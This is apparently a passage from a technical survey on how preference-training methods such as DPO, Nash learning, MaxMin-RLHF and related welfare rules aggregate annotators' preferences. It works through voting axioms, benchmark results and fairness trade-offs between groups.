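Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, compared three methods for training Llama 3 8B Instruct, running each configuration three times. On AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that Tsai and colleagues also used, the model's length-adjusted win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge was 28.6% before training. It rose to 40.8% with XPO, a form of DPO that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers, to 45.8% with an existing Nash method called INPO, and to 47.9% with their own Nash method, DENPO. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, XPO scored 45.3%, INPO 50.8% and DENPO 55.1%. The researchers tried four settings for each Nash method but only one for XPO, which gave the Nash methods an advantage. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game from two policies to many and also reports better results than its baselines.

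The two recent comparisons provide little evidence about Nash learning as a voting rule. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores as training feedback, and Nan and colleagues used a reward model. Both methods gave each answer to a prompt a single score, so the feedback contained no cycles and no disagreement between groups of people. The gains support repeated training on fresh answers from the current model, which developers can also do with DPO.

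### What speaks for the rule

The main argument for maximal lotteries is the axioms they satisfy. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. There will seldom be one among millions of possible answers, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that the lottery still chooses only from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group by majority vote. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain several good summaries that majorities prefer to all others. A Smith set always exists, but the larger it is, the weaker this guarantee becomes, and a large cycle can put nearly every answer in the set.

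Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the other answers' shares in Nash learning. If the model writes A twice in the three-group example, the two copies share A's 50%, while B keeps 20% and C keeps 30%. Under Borda, the same copy was enough to put A ahead of B.

Maximal lotteries also treat separate groups consistently. If the same lottery is maximal for annotators in France and for annotators in Brazil, it is maximal for both together, because its margins in the combined group are weighted averages of its margins in the two countries, and an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both this condition and a strong form of clone independence. No rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy both. This is a second uniqueness result,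 alongside the version of Arrow's theorem for lotteries, and it strengthens the case for the rule. There is still room for disagreement because the rule fails other axioms, including monotonicity. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee on average welfare available from single comparisons.

### Objections

A bare majority can determine every answer the lottery gives. In the two-group example it always gives A, which 49 of the 100 annotators like least. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy suits a diverse population better than RLHF, and give an example with groups of 30%, 35% and 35%. Each group cares about a different pair among three answers and chooses at random on the other pairs. The lottery gives the answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and small changes in the groups' sizes barely change these figures. RLHF without a KL penalty gives one answer every time and switches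 to another once the first group exceeds a third. But the lottery mixes answers here because the majorities form a cycle. When two camps simply disagree, it gives the larger camp's answer every time, and the rule does not guarantee any group a share in proportion to its size. A KL penalty gives the minority's answer some probability, such as the 27% for B at τ = 0.01, but the amount depends on the base model and on the value of τ the developers chose.

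Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the result, however similar they are. Suppose A and B are the only answers and A leads by 51 to 49. The model then writes A′, a reworded A. A′ beats A by 51 to 49, but two annotators who prefer A to B dislike the new wording enough to rank A′ below B, so B beats A′ by 51 to 49. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to a third. This happens only when the contest between A and B is close enough for the rewording to reverse it. If A led B by 60 to 40, A′ would also beat B, and B's probability would stay at zero.

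A user may not want a random answer. In the three-group example, two people who ask the same question can get opposite advice, and whichever answer the model draws, most annotators would have preferred another. Language models already sample their answers, though, so Nash learning does not introduce the randomness, and when majority preferences form a cycle, any answer will disappoint someone. Variety may be welcome in creative requests, but it is harder to accept for medical or legal questions, where people reasonably expect the same answer as their neighbour. Developers could draw one answer and give it to everyone, but only the method of choosing it would be fair.

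Training also takes more computation and is less certain to reach its target. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, attributes this uncertainty to the objective, which maximises over one policy while minimising over another and so requires small, cautious updates. The procedure that Tsai and colleagues followed uses nearly 64,000 prompts, for which the model must write about 320,000 new answers and GPT-4o must score both those answers and its own. Collecting that many human judgements in every training run would be slow and costly, so an AI judge usually replaces human annotators. The equilibrium then reflects the judge's preferences, and the fairness axioms apply to people only as far as the judge represents them.

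Nan and colleagues identify a deeper problem with self-play, which compares only answers that the model already tends to write and so may never try a good answer that the base model almost never gives. In a case they construct, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, even a billion samples would leave it at least 90% likely to be far from the equilibrium. Their remedy, DENPO, trains a second policy, an explorer, to write answers in areas where the comparisons so far give the least information about the current policy. It also adds a term that keeps each update close to the model's recent output. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation, though they don't isolate exploration as the cause. With the largest updates and weakest penalty they tried, INPO fell to 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2, below the untrained model, while DENPO had its best result.

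### Lotteries over models

The same rule can compare whole models instead of answers. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied it to votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The lottery gives a set of leading models and a probability for each, instead of a ranking. Releasing several copies of one model therefore gains its developer nothing, but a bare majority can again determine the whole result. When votes from all users were pooled, the lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, although that model did noticeably worse for prompts in some languages.

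They also show that a small change in who votes can sharply change the result. Suppose that among English-language prompts, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each by 80 to 20. Among Spanish-language prompts, the results are the same, except that model 3 beats model 1 by 80 to 20, which makes a cycle. If 51% of the votes come from English prompts, the lottery gives model 1 all the weight. If only 49% come from English prompts, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets the remaining 1%.

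Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible mixtures of voters. When they allowed any mixture of language groups, the robust lottery spread its weight over four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4), and its lowest win rate in any group was higher than the ordinary lottery's. Win rates fell slightly in the groups that had done best under the ordinary lottery. The robust lottery's win rate was about 2 points lower on votes the researchers had held back than on the votes used to compute the lottery, compared with 6 points lower for the ordinary lottery.

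## How one annotator's change moves a model trained with DPO or Nash learning

A model trained with DPO or Nash learning depends on the base model's probabilities as well as on annotators' preferences. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) therefore treats a training method as a voting rule that takes a profile and the base model's probability of giving each candidate answer, and outputs a new set of probabilities. This makes it possible to change one annotator's data, keep everything else the same, and calculate whether the model moves in the right direction.

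The framework assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately. In a real network, training on a comparison of two answers also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Holliday and colleagues leave out this effect so that any fault they find comes from how the method combines preferences.

Vojnović also treats the base model as part of the rule, in a setting where several models observe one another as they train. The models can disagree permanently if each stays close to its own fixed starting point, but a single rule governs the whole network if each stays close to an average of its neighbours' current policies.

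### Two formulas and three requirements

For DPO, the rule is the formula from the first section, with the Bradley–Terry scores r(y):

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

For Nash learning, it is the fixed point from the last section:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

DPO multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends only on the profile. In Nash learning, this factor also depends on the final policy π, and therefore on the base model. Holliday and colleagues test both rules against three requirements.

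- Monotonicity, restated for probabilities: moving an answer up one annotator's ranking must not lower its probability.
- Involvement: if a new annotator ranks an answer first, its probability must not fall, and if they rank it last, its probability must not rise.
- Commutativity: if developers train on one group's preferences and then on another's, starting the second stage from the result of the first, the order of the groups must not matter.

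Commutativity comes from Bayesian epistemology, where two pieces of evidence should lead to the same belief whichever comes first. The table includes a third rule, a Borda count weighted by the base model's probabilities.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash learning | Only if τ is at least 3/8, or 1/8 for complete rankings | No | No |
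| Weighted Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a new supporter can hurt an answer under DPO

In a small case from the proof, three annotators rank the answers A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, B, A. A fourth then ranks them A, B, C, which gives both A and B a win over C, the strongest answer. B had no wins over C before, so the fit raises B's score relative to C by 1.19, but A's by only 1.15. A's lead over B therefore shrinks from 1.145 to 1.099, although the new annotator ranked A first.

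If the base model almost never gives C, the result depends only on how A compares with B. Suppose the base model also gives B 59,000 times as often as A. At τ = 0.1, the fourth annotator's change then lowers the trained model's probability of giving A from 61% to 50%.

The Borda count would have given A two more points and B only one. DPO's scores rank the answers in Borda order both before and after the change, but the gaps between the scores don't correspond to the gaps in Borda points. Holliday and colleagues conclude that DPO is less like the Borda count than people often say.

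They found a much larger effect in CoVal, a dataset of people's rankings of model answers that OpenAI published. For one prompt with four answers, the base model Mistral Nemo gives answer c almost every time and answer b about once in 77 trillion times. The existing annotators prefer b to c so strongly that DPO at τ = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, raises b's probability to 0.87. Adding one annotator who ranks b first cuts that probability to 0.27. A shift of only about 0.3 in the fitted scores is enough to reduce the odds of b by a factor of 19, because DPO divides the scores by τ, which multiplies the shift by ten. For another prompt and base model, adding an annotator who ranks an answer last raises that answer's probability from 0.07 to 0.999.

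Such large swings depend on a base model that gives the answers very unequal probabilities. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four answers equal base probabilities, DPO's breaches in CoVal were negligible.

### Why Nash learning can punish support

Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity when majorities form a cycle. In a profile similar to the three-group example, 35 annotators rank A, B, C; 30 rank B, C, A; 30 rank C, A, B; and 5 rank B, A, C. The maximal lottery gives A 44% of the time, B 22% and C 33%. If the last five annotators move A to first place, A's share falls to 40%, B's to 20%, and C's rises to 40%.

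This happens because the lottery's average margin against A has to be zero. When A beats B by more, the lottery must put more probability on C, which beats A, to keep that average at zero.

A strong KL penalty prevents an answer from losing probability when an annotator moves it up. The direct effect of moving an answer up always raises its probability, but the move also changes the probabilities of the other answers, and this feedback can lower it. In the three-answer case in the proof, the direct effect is proportional to 1/τ and the feedback to 1/τ², so the feedback can outweigh the direct effect only when τ is small. Holliday and colleagues prove that the exact threshold for τ is 1/8 if every annotator ranks all the answers, with or without ties. If annotators may compare only some of the pairs, as in most training data, the threshold is 3/8.

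These thresholds are far above the values that developers use. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported their results at 0.008. At τ = 3/8, training could raise the odds of one answer over another by a factor of at most 14, so the trained model would stay close to the original.

Nash learning violates involvement at every value of τ, even when annotators agree on the best answer. Suppose two annotators both rank four answers in the order A, C, B, D, and a third joins who ranks them A, D, B, C. With a uniform base model and τ = 0.5, A's probability falls from 48.5% to 47.6%, although all three annotators rank it first. The third annotator reverses the order of the other three answers, which makes them more evenly matched. The model can then spread probability more evenly among them, which reduces the KL penalty, so their combined probability rises slightly. The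 effect can be much larger in CoVal. In one case with a uniform base model and τ = 0.01, adding an annotator who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 23% to 4%.

### Training in stages

Under DPO, each stage multiplies the current probabilities by factors that depend only on that stage's profile, so the order of the stages doesn't affect the final probabilities. The number of stages still matters, because training twice on the same preferences has the same effect as halving τ.

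Under Nash learning, the factors in the second stage depend on the policy from the first. In one CoVal case, Holliday and colleagues split the annotators for a prompt into two groups and started from a uniform base model with τ = 0.01. When they trained on the first group and then the second, the model gave one answer 98% of the time. When they reversed the order, it almost always gave a different answer. Developers often train models in several stages, so the order in which they collect and use feedback could unintentionally decide the outcome.

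### A Borda rule that meets all three requirements

The third rule replaces the fitted scores with Borda points. B(y) is the number of points y earns, with half a point for each tie or missing comparison, and κ is a fixed positive number that sets the effect of each point:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(κ · B(y))

With four answers, a new annotator gives their favourite three points and any other answer at most two. The favourite's lead over every rival therefore grows by at least one point, so if it was already winning, it still wins, as involvement requires.

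Holliday and colleagues show how to train a model this way with a method they call Borda-IPO. Developers first count each answer's points in one pass through the data. They then fit the policy with a squared-error loss so that, for every pair of answers, the difference in log(π(y) / π_base(y)) equals κ times the difference in points.

An existing method, identity preference optimization (IPO), produces this rule when every annotator ranks all the answers. But its κ is 1 / (τ · number of answers · number of annotators), which shrinks as annotators join, so involvement can fail. Suppose two annotators rank X, Y, Z, and the base model gives X and Z equally often and Y almost never. With τ = 1, adding a third annotator who ranks X, Z, Y lowers the trained model's probability of giving X from 66% to 64%.

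Keeping κ fixed avoids this, but ten times as many annotators with the same preferences then have ten times the effect on the log-odds, so developers have to choose κ to suit the size of the dataset. The rule also shares Borda's other weaknesses, including that it is sensitive to near-duplicates and can fail to choose a Condorcet winner.

### How often it happens in CoVal

Holliday and colleagues looked for breaches in 1,399 CoVal profiles, each with four answers and about 17 annotators on average. They took the base probabilities from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo. In most profiles, no single annotator could change any answer's probability by at least one percentage point. The researchers therefore report breach rates only among the profiles where one annotator could, and count only breaches of at least one point. The ranges below cover the three base models.

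| Requirement and method | Profiles one annotator can affect | Share of these with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | 171 to 211 | 3.5% to 6.6% |
| Monotonicity, Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 73 to 91 | 0% |
| Involvement, Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | 110 to 148 | 4.1% to 10.1% |
| Involvement, DPO, τ = 0.1 | 105 to 158 | 13.9% to 19.6% |

At τ = 0.1, between 1.2% and 1.7% of all the profiles that DPO's formula covers contain an involvement breach. For most combinations of method and requirement, the median breach changed an answer's probability by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Breaches of every kind still occurred when the base probabilities were made less extreme, though some were smaller.

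Order effects were much more common. Under Nash learning at τ = 0.01, between 18% and 21% of all profiles could be split into two groups whose order changed the result by at least one percentage point. In half of those profiles the change was 35 points or more. These figures are lower bounds, because there were too many possible splits to check every one. But a profile counts if any checked split has this effect, so order could be much less likely to matter for a particular pair of training stages.

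### What happened in training

To test whether the formulas describe real training, the researchers trained the three models on individual CoVal profiles, with a separate small set of added weights for each profile. They chose the profiles where the theory predicted a noticeable change from the base model. DPO matched its formula closely and reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted involvement breaches.

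The match was weaker when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on 154 profiles together, because what the model learned from one prompt affected its answers to others. Training on many profiles at once is closer to how developers train models, so the formula is a less reliable guide to any single prompt in a full training run.

Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, closely matched its theory on most profiles but departed far from it on some. In the worst cases, annotators strongly supported an answer that the base model almost never gave. In theory, the trained model should have given that answer nearly all the time, but training moved it to another answer that had been more likely from the start. The researchers could not fix this by changing the training settings. The problem resembles the exploration failure that Nan and colleagues described for self-play. Violations of monotonicity and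 involvement were infrequent and mostly small, but large order effects appeared in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted them.

### Do rare breaches matter?

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, describe two reactions to breaches like these. One is that they are serious only if they happen often. The other is that even a rare breach can reveal a mistaken principle behind the rule, which casts doubt on all its choices. They also argue that the objection does not depend on voters staying away for tactical reasons, because dropping an answer in response to more support is perverse even if everyone takes part honestly.

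The breaches of monotonicity and involvement are a modest problem judged by their frequency, but a larger dataset would not necessarily remove them. DPO and Nash learning use only the shares of annotators who prefer each answer, so a like-minded group making up 6% of a thousand annotators has the same effect as one person among 17.

Whether DPO's breach shows a mistaken principle depends on what a comparison means. If all annotators are estimating the same underlying quality, a win over the strongest answer is good evidence for B, and B can reasonably gain more than A. If annotators are saying what they want, the newcomer asked for A and the model moved away from it. DPO's fit assumes that annotators are estimating a shared quality, which the evidence of divided preferences makes doubtful for contested questions.

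For Nash learning, the breaches result partly from respecting majorities, since many rules that always choose a Condorcet winner also violate involvement. Holliday and colleagues doubt that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries are more compelling than monotonicity, though they don't reject the method. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) adds that once training includes a penalty, the lottery's guarantees, such as always choosing a Condorcet winner, depend on the penalty used. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim et al. (2026) instead construct a policy that satisfies monotonicity and Pareto efficiency by design.

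## Protecting the worst-off group

None of the requirements discussed so far limits how badly a model may treat a group. Nash learning can give the larger of two groups its favourite answer every time, and a policy that maximises average utility may still leave some people with almost none. To prevent this, developers can change what training maximises.

### Sum, product and minimum

A welfare function combines the utilities of several groups into one number. Write u_g for group g's average utility under a policy and w_g for its share of the population. The three most common welfare functions are:

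- the weighted sum, or average: Σ w_g · u_g
- the product, or Nash welfare: Π u_g^(w_g)
- the minimum: min u_g

All three belong to one family, the power means:

W_p = (Σ w_g · u_g^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

The power mean with parameter p equals the average at p = 1. It approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards −∞. Lowering p gives more weight to gains for badly off groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves, under some conditions, that once the parameter of such a family is low enough, the best choice is the one that maximises the minimum, whatever positive weights the groups have. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group combine several objectives with its own value of p, and looks for a policy close to every group's target.

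In the compromise case from the section on welfare, always giving B yields 0.9 for the 51 annotators and 1 for the 49. Max-min, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off group, gives A about 9% of the time and B otherwise, so both groups get 0.909. The average falls only from 0.949 to 0.909, but each of the 49 loses ten times as much as each of the 51 gains.

In the lopsided case, the choice of welfare function matters much more.

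| What the policy maximises | How often it gives A | Utility of the 51 | Utility of the 49 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.559 |
| Nash welfare | 97% | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.545 |
| Power mean with p = −1 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.323 |
| Minimum | 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.190 |

Compared with always giving A, max-min leaves each of the 51 with 0.81 less and each of the 49 with 0.09 more. No answer gives any of the 49 more than 0.2, so max-min keeps the 51 close to that level too.

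### Utilities on a common scale

These results depend on measuring both groups' utilities on the same scale. Adding 0.9 to every utility of the 49 would change none of their preferences, but max-min would then give A every time. Comparisons show only the gaps between scores, so they cannot show whether the 0.9 should be included. Adding a constant to one group's utilities does not affect which policy has the highest average, but multiplying them by a constant can. The policy with the highest Nash welfare can change under addition but not under multiplication.

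Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid both problems by treating whole policies as the alternatives in a vote. They measure how much a person likes a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. This percentile doesn't change if a constant is added to someone's utilities or if they are multiplied by a positive number. The rule chooses a policy that makes the lowest percentile as high as possible.

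In the lopsided case, this rule gives A 41% of the time, and each group prefers the result to 67% of all possible policies. For any number of people, some policy ranks at or above the 36.8th percentile (1/e) for everyone. This guarantee is weak, because for a single prompt, giving each answer with equal probability meets it. The best policy often does much better.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the percentile rule on a simulated problem in which an inspector can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Ten simulated people cared about different warehouses and expressed their losses on different scales. The Gini index of their outcomes, which is zero when everybody does equally well, was 0.06 under the percentile rule, 0.20 when maximising the sum and 0.21 under max-min. Max-min did badly because it compares raw numbers, so a large number counted as a large loss whatever the scale.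 The percentile rule is difficult to apply to language models because percentiles depend on which answers are possible, so near-duplicate answers can change them, as they change Borda scores.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied max-min to the training of language models. Its method needs data that record who made each comparison.

1. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
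2. They assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. They refit each reward model to its own annotators' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and repeat the assignment until the groups settle.
4. At each step of policy training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty.

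The last step compares rewards from models fitted separately, whose zero points are arbitrary, so it can pick the wrong group as worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility theorem. It gives a lower bound on how much worse a group does under RLHF with a single reward model than under a policy trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. When groups conflict, any single policy, including the max-min policy, leaves some group worse off than its own policy would. The theorem therefore shows that pooling neglects small groups, but not that max-min can satisfy everyone.

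In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews. The 80% majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about positivity.

The main experiment used a larger model, Tulu 2 7B, and three pairs of annotator groups simulated by GPT-4. The method sorted every annotator into the correct group within four rounds. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the untrained one, with a slash separating the two groups' figures. In the last column, the first group supplied ten times as many annotators as the second.

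| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | RLHF, equal groups | RLHF, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When the groups were unequal in size, RLHF made the model worse for the minority than it was before training, while MaxMin-RLHF improved it for both groups. GPT-4 also judged the answers. There were only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences could be chance.

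### When the worst-off group supplies little data

The group that most needs protection may have too few annotators to train a good reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups did about equally well only once the minority share reached about 20%.

The proposed remedy is to train one shared layer on everybody's comparisons and give each group only a small set of separate weights. The shared layer learns traits that matter to several groups, such as correctness, and each group's weights record how much that group values each trait. The method still aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

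The tests used film reviews and maths problems. For the reviews, both groups liked brevity, and the minority also wanted a positive tone. For the maths problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, question-led ones, but both groups gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
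|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so neither method came close to what better data would allow. On maths, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data. Sharing helps most when data are scarce and the groups want similar things.

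Sorting annotators into groups is also harder than the test by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 annotators who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Their automatic grouping scored 0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and 0 is no better than chance. Separate reward models still raised agreement with annotators from 46.9% to 67.9%, but a gap of 9.6 percentage points remained between the best and worst served groups. They did not train a policy, so they did not test the step where the groups' interests conflict.

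### Giving lagging groups more weight

Max-min training learns from only one group at each step. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead uses every group and gives more weight to those the model has served badly. The method is federated, meaning each group keeps its preference data on its own machines. A central server sends the model's answers to each group, which scores them with a local predictor of its members' preferences and returns only the scores.

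Each group's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h) / 0.1), where h is a running average of its past scores. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. With many groups, the combined reward is close to a weighted average of their scores. When all groups score nearly the same, the server switches to a plain average.

The researchers tested three small models on survey questions from GlobalQA, which covers opinions in different countries, and OpinionQA, which covers demographic groups in the United States. Each model had to predict either what share of a group would choose each option or how the group would rank the options. The table gives Llama 3.2 3B's average score across groups, followed by the lowest group's score.

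| Task | Average reward | Minimum reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, shares | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalQA, rankings | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| OpinionQA, shares | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, rankings | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA's largest gain for the lowest group was 28% over average-reward training, with Gemma 2 2B on GlobalQA rankings. But with the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, minimum-reward training had a higher average than APPA on OpinionQA shares (0.823 against 0.780).

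In two of the four rows, training on the minimum left the lowest-scoring group slightly worse off than training on the average. One possible reason is that Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' scores separately for each answer, whereas MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average over many answers. In the lopsided case, A and B both give their less satisfied group 0.1, so taking the minimum for each answer scores them equally and leaves out the benefit of mixing them. The same predictors supplied both the training rewards and the test targets, so the scores measure agreement with predicted opinions rather than with people.

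### Capping harm

A designer may want the highest average utility that leaves nobody too badly off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, shows how to calculate it when utilities are linear in an answer's features.

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and let Δ be the difference between their features. A person with weights v gains v · Δ if the model picks the first option instead of the second. A model with weights θ picks the first with probability σ(θ · Δ). Compared with tossing a coin, the person's average gain is

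average of (v · Δ) · (σ(θ · Δ) − 1/2) = v · ψ

where ψ = average of Δ · (σ(θ · Δ) − 1/2)

The vector ψ is the model's impact. It does not depend on v, so one vector determines the model's effect on everyone, and each person's welfare is linear in ψ.

In each decision, the number that multiplies Δ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If these numbers could vary independently, the possible impacts would form a convex set, because a mixture of two allowed lists of numbers is also allowed. The numbers all depend on the same model weights, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that models can still produce every impact inside the set. Designers can therefore choose an impact and then find a model that produces it.

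A cap on harm sets a floor b on the welfare of a person or group, requiring v · ψ ≥ b. Maximising average welfare under such floors is a linear program. Its solution also maximises a weighted average of welfare in which people whose floors bind get extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight.

For example, suppose half of a model's decisions are about whether to answer directly and the other half are about whether to cite sources. Directness is worth 2 to 90% of people and −4 to the other 10%, and citing sources is worth 1 to everyone. In each row below, the model always cites sources.

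| Requirement | Chance of a direct answer | Welfare of the 90% | Welfare of the 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| No group loses more than the average gain | 88% | 0.63 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| No group does worse than under a coin toss | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Highest minimum | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows what Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, where people accept a personal loss if it benefits society enough. The floor in the third row has the same effect as raising the minority's weight from 0.10 to 0.45. A model can always meet that floor by tossing a coin, but higher floors may be impossible to meet.

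The researchers applied the framework to real choices about kidney patients, recipients of donated food, model answers and trolley problems, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They fitted linear weights to each person's choices. The table compares the best average with random dictatorship, which gives each person an equal chance of deciding for everyone.

| Choices | Unseen choices that the linear weights predicted | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
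|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Food recipients | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Model answers | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 41.8% |

In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much each mattered. In the other two datasets, many also disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. Random dictatorship lost more welfare where majorities on individual decisions were narrower.

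Wojtowicz and colleagues report the effect of harm floors mainly for the model answers, which 2,387 annotators compared. RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising the average all left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. The researchers calculated these outcomes from the fitted weights and did not train a language model.

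### Who draws the groups, and how much a small group can demand

A max-min policy protects only the groups that its designers define. Suppose they sort a population with the lopsided preferences by region, and every region has the same 51 to 49 split. All regions then have the same average utility under any policy, so max-min maximises the average for the whole population. It gives A every time, and 49% of people get a utility of 0.1.

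Inferring groups from people's choices avoids relying on such labels, but developers still choose how many groups to look for. Individual floors remove the need for groups, but they require an estimate of each person's preferences, and the fitted weights predicted only 60% of unseen choices in the trolley data. A floor calculated from weights this inaccurate may not protect the real person. It also covers only people whose preferences the developers have estimated, and most users never annotate anything.

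Max-min also ignores group size. If the dissatisfied group in the lopsided case made up 1% of the population instead of 49%, the policy would still give A only 10% of the time, and the average would be 0.19 instead of 0.991. Dividing a group into smaller groups with the same preferences does not increase its influence, but a very small group with unusual preferences can determine the whole policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a milder version of this with harm floors, where a few annotators with binding floors accounted for most of the loss to everyone else.

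A floor is meant to protect a few people from the majority, so a large loss to everyone else does not by itself make the protection wrong. But it is a reason to prefer floors or a moderate power mean to strict max-min. Maximizing Nash welfare would mean giving A every time if the dissatisfied group were only 1% of the population. A floor that limited each person's loss to, say, 5% of their best possible outcome would protect people from severe harm without holding everyone else down to the level of the person who is hardest to please. Somebody must still choose the number, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who that should be. In standard training, whoever recruits the annotators makes a similar choice without stating it, because the recruitment determines how much each group counts.

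## Giving each group its share of the model's answers

Max-min gives a small group as much protection as a large one. Proportionality instead makes a group's influence proportional to its size, so if 49% of annotators favour B, the model should give B about 49% of the time.

Neither RLHF nor Nash learning gives each group its share of the model's answers. Kim et al. point out that with two possible answers, A and B, and no KL penalty, both methods always give A when slightly more than half of annotators prefer it, and always give B when slightly fewer do. A KL penalty makes this change continuous but still steep. Suppose the base model gives both answers equally often and the penalty's weight is τ = 0.01. If two annotators in a hundred switch to A, raising its support from 49% to 51%, A's probability rises from 2% to 98% under RLHF and from 27% to 73% under Nash learning.

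### How training exaggerates a majority

With only two answers, the policy that RLHF or DPO produces has a simple form. If p(y) is the share of annotators who prefer y to the other answer, then

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · p(y)^(1/τ)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this formula and notes that developers usually set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the annotators' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the base model gives two answers equally often and 80% of annotators prefer one of them, that answer appears 99.9999% of the time after training at τ = 0.1.

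This is an example of preference collapse, in which optimisation narrows a policy more than the reward justifies. The reward model still encodes the 80 to 20 split as a score gap of about 1.4, but the trained policy almost never gives the answer the minority prefers.

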